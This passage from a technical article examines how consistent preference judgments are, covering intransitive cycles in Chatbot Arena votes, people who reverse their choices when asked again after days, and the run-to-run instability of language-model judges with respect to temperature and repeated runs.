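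Repeating 5 percent of the questions in a 10,000-item task would add an estimated $250 to a $5,000 budget. This would measure how consistent raters are, but separating the three accounts would require the additional tests in the protocol described earlier.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Datasets without repeated questions can still show whether a single set of scores fits the choices, because if one does, the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle. Xing tested this with Chatbot Arena data containing 57,477 comparisons among 64 language models. Dropping ties and keeping only connected pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

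Xing split the log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a circular remainder, and measured each part by its weighted sum of squares. The circular part made up 4.2 percent of the total. Some of this would appear by chance even if the Bradley-Terry formula were true, so Xing fitted the formula and simulated 2,000 new sets of votes from it. The circular share averaged 2.5 percent in the simulations and was at least as large as in the real votes in about 0.8 percent of them (p = 0.008). This is fairly strong evidence that giving each model a single score does not explain these votes.

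The misfit is small, though. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for sampling noise. For evenly matched models, these losses correspond to errors of about 3.4 and 2.1 percentage points in the predicted win rate. The evidence of misfit weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and it disappears when that analysis includes pairs with fewer votes.

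Xing notes that the circular part need not come from uneven attention, because the votes combine many people and many prompts. Suppose half the votes are on coding prompts and half on writing prompts, and all voters follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. For coding, model A scores 2 points above both B and C. For writing, A and B both score 2 points above C. The win rates are then:

| Votes | A over B | B over C | A over C |
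|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| Writing | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Both together | 69% | 69% | 88% |

Given 69 percent for each of the first two pairs, the formula predicts 83 percent for A over C, so the combined votes violate it even though each half fits it exactly. The same numbers would arise if half the voters cared only about coding and the other half only about writing, or if each voter's priorities changed from day to day. Trembles and uneven noise could also produce a circular part. Xing's test is therefore evidence against a single score with constant noise, but it can't distinguish among the other explanations.

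### Asking people again

A few recent studies have deliberately repeated questions. In the most relevant, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored information about the person and the other did not. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 percent).

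The other 32 percent is an upper limit on the reversal rate, because some participants may have changed their answer to "about the same". Even so, it is well above the 18.4 percent in the lottery experiment described at the start. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points.

People repeated 74 percent of the choices they had first described as "much better" and 59 percent of those they had described as "slightly better". Fechnerian error, unlike a constant tremble rate, would produce this pattern, but the sample is so small that the difference could easily be chance. The researchers kept only the stronger preferences for their reward model, which then predicted 72.8 percent of choices. If all the changes were full reversals, even someone who knew which answer each person usually preferred could predict at most about 85 percent of these choices. Much of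 the model's apparent error may therefore come from inconsistency in the raters.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a much larger study of moral choices, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight listed facts favored the same patient and less consistent when the facts were more evenly divided, which is again evidence against a constant tremble rate.

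Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models differed more when the sessions were further apart. Some people's preferences probably changed, because independent errors around a fixed preference would not produce this pattern. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts, which could reflect a more considered view or fatigue.

Raters can be more consistent when they aren't asked for a preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in the opposite order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. But on a preference scale, a one-point change could turn a slight preference into a tie.

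People may not recognize their own choices. In another experiment by Wu, 50 participants picked the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, they saw the answer they had rejected labeled as their choice. They noticed the switch only 9 percent of the time, and many defended the rejected answer. Raters' explanations are therefore poor evidence of why they chose an answer. The experiment doesn't measure reversals, because participants judged each pair only once. But it suggests that when researchers repeat a question days later, raters' memory of their first choice may inflate consistency less than researchers might fear.

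### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers. The consistency of these judges is easy to test because they don't get tired and a fresh run has no memory of the last one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. One judge never changed its verdict on eight of the pairs and the other never did on ten, but each also had eight pairs where more than 20 percent of its verdicts differed from its most common one.

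Many of the unstable verdicts were on pairs of answers that the judge scored nearly equally when rating them separately. This looks like Fechnerian error, although the separate scores averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for differences to appear. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers, so a preference for the first position may have caused some of the changes in verdict.

One source of randomness in AI judges is a setting called *temperature*. If a judge must answer with one of two words, and its internal scores for the words are a and b, it picks the first with probability

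σ((a − b)/T),

where T is the temperature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula for a single pair, with T as the noise scale. If a − b is 1, the judge picks the first answer 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent at 0.5. A reward model fitted to these verdicts would learn a gap of 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, although nothing about the answers had changed. (Many judges write out their reasoning first, which adds further variation.) *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement between runs was only 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

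The judge sometimes changes its verdict on the same comparison even at a temperature of zero, which should make its verdicts identical. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on standard tests. On Arena-Hard, the main judge's verdicts flipped 4.9 percent of the time overall and about 40 percent of the time on comparisons where it ever wavered. These figures imply that it wavered on about 12 percent of comparisons. If the same number of flips had come from an error rate that was constant across comparisons, it would have wavered on at least 22 percent. The instability is therefore concentrated in a minority of comparisons, as it is with people. Ayyagari suspects that the cause is small differences in how shared servers carry out the calculations, but did not test this.

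Repeating a judgment can make it more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that, in spotting factual errors in summaries, the majority verdict from three runs matched human labels 1 to 3 percentage points more often than a single run did, so at least some of the variation was error by human standards. On comparisons of chatbot conversations, their most reliable judge gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3 percent of the time. This means that a randomly chosen pair of its runs would disagree in at least about 26 percent of cases.

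A consistent judge may still be wrong. The steadiest judge in Ayyagari's study flipped only 0.13 percent of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, far fewer than a human rater would. The study's main judge reproduced 12 expected pairwise rankings of language models in all ten runs, but only eight of these held with every other judge that evaluated them.
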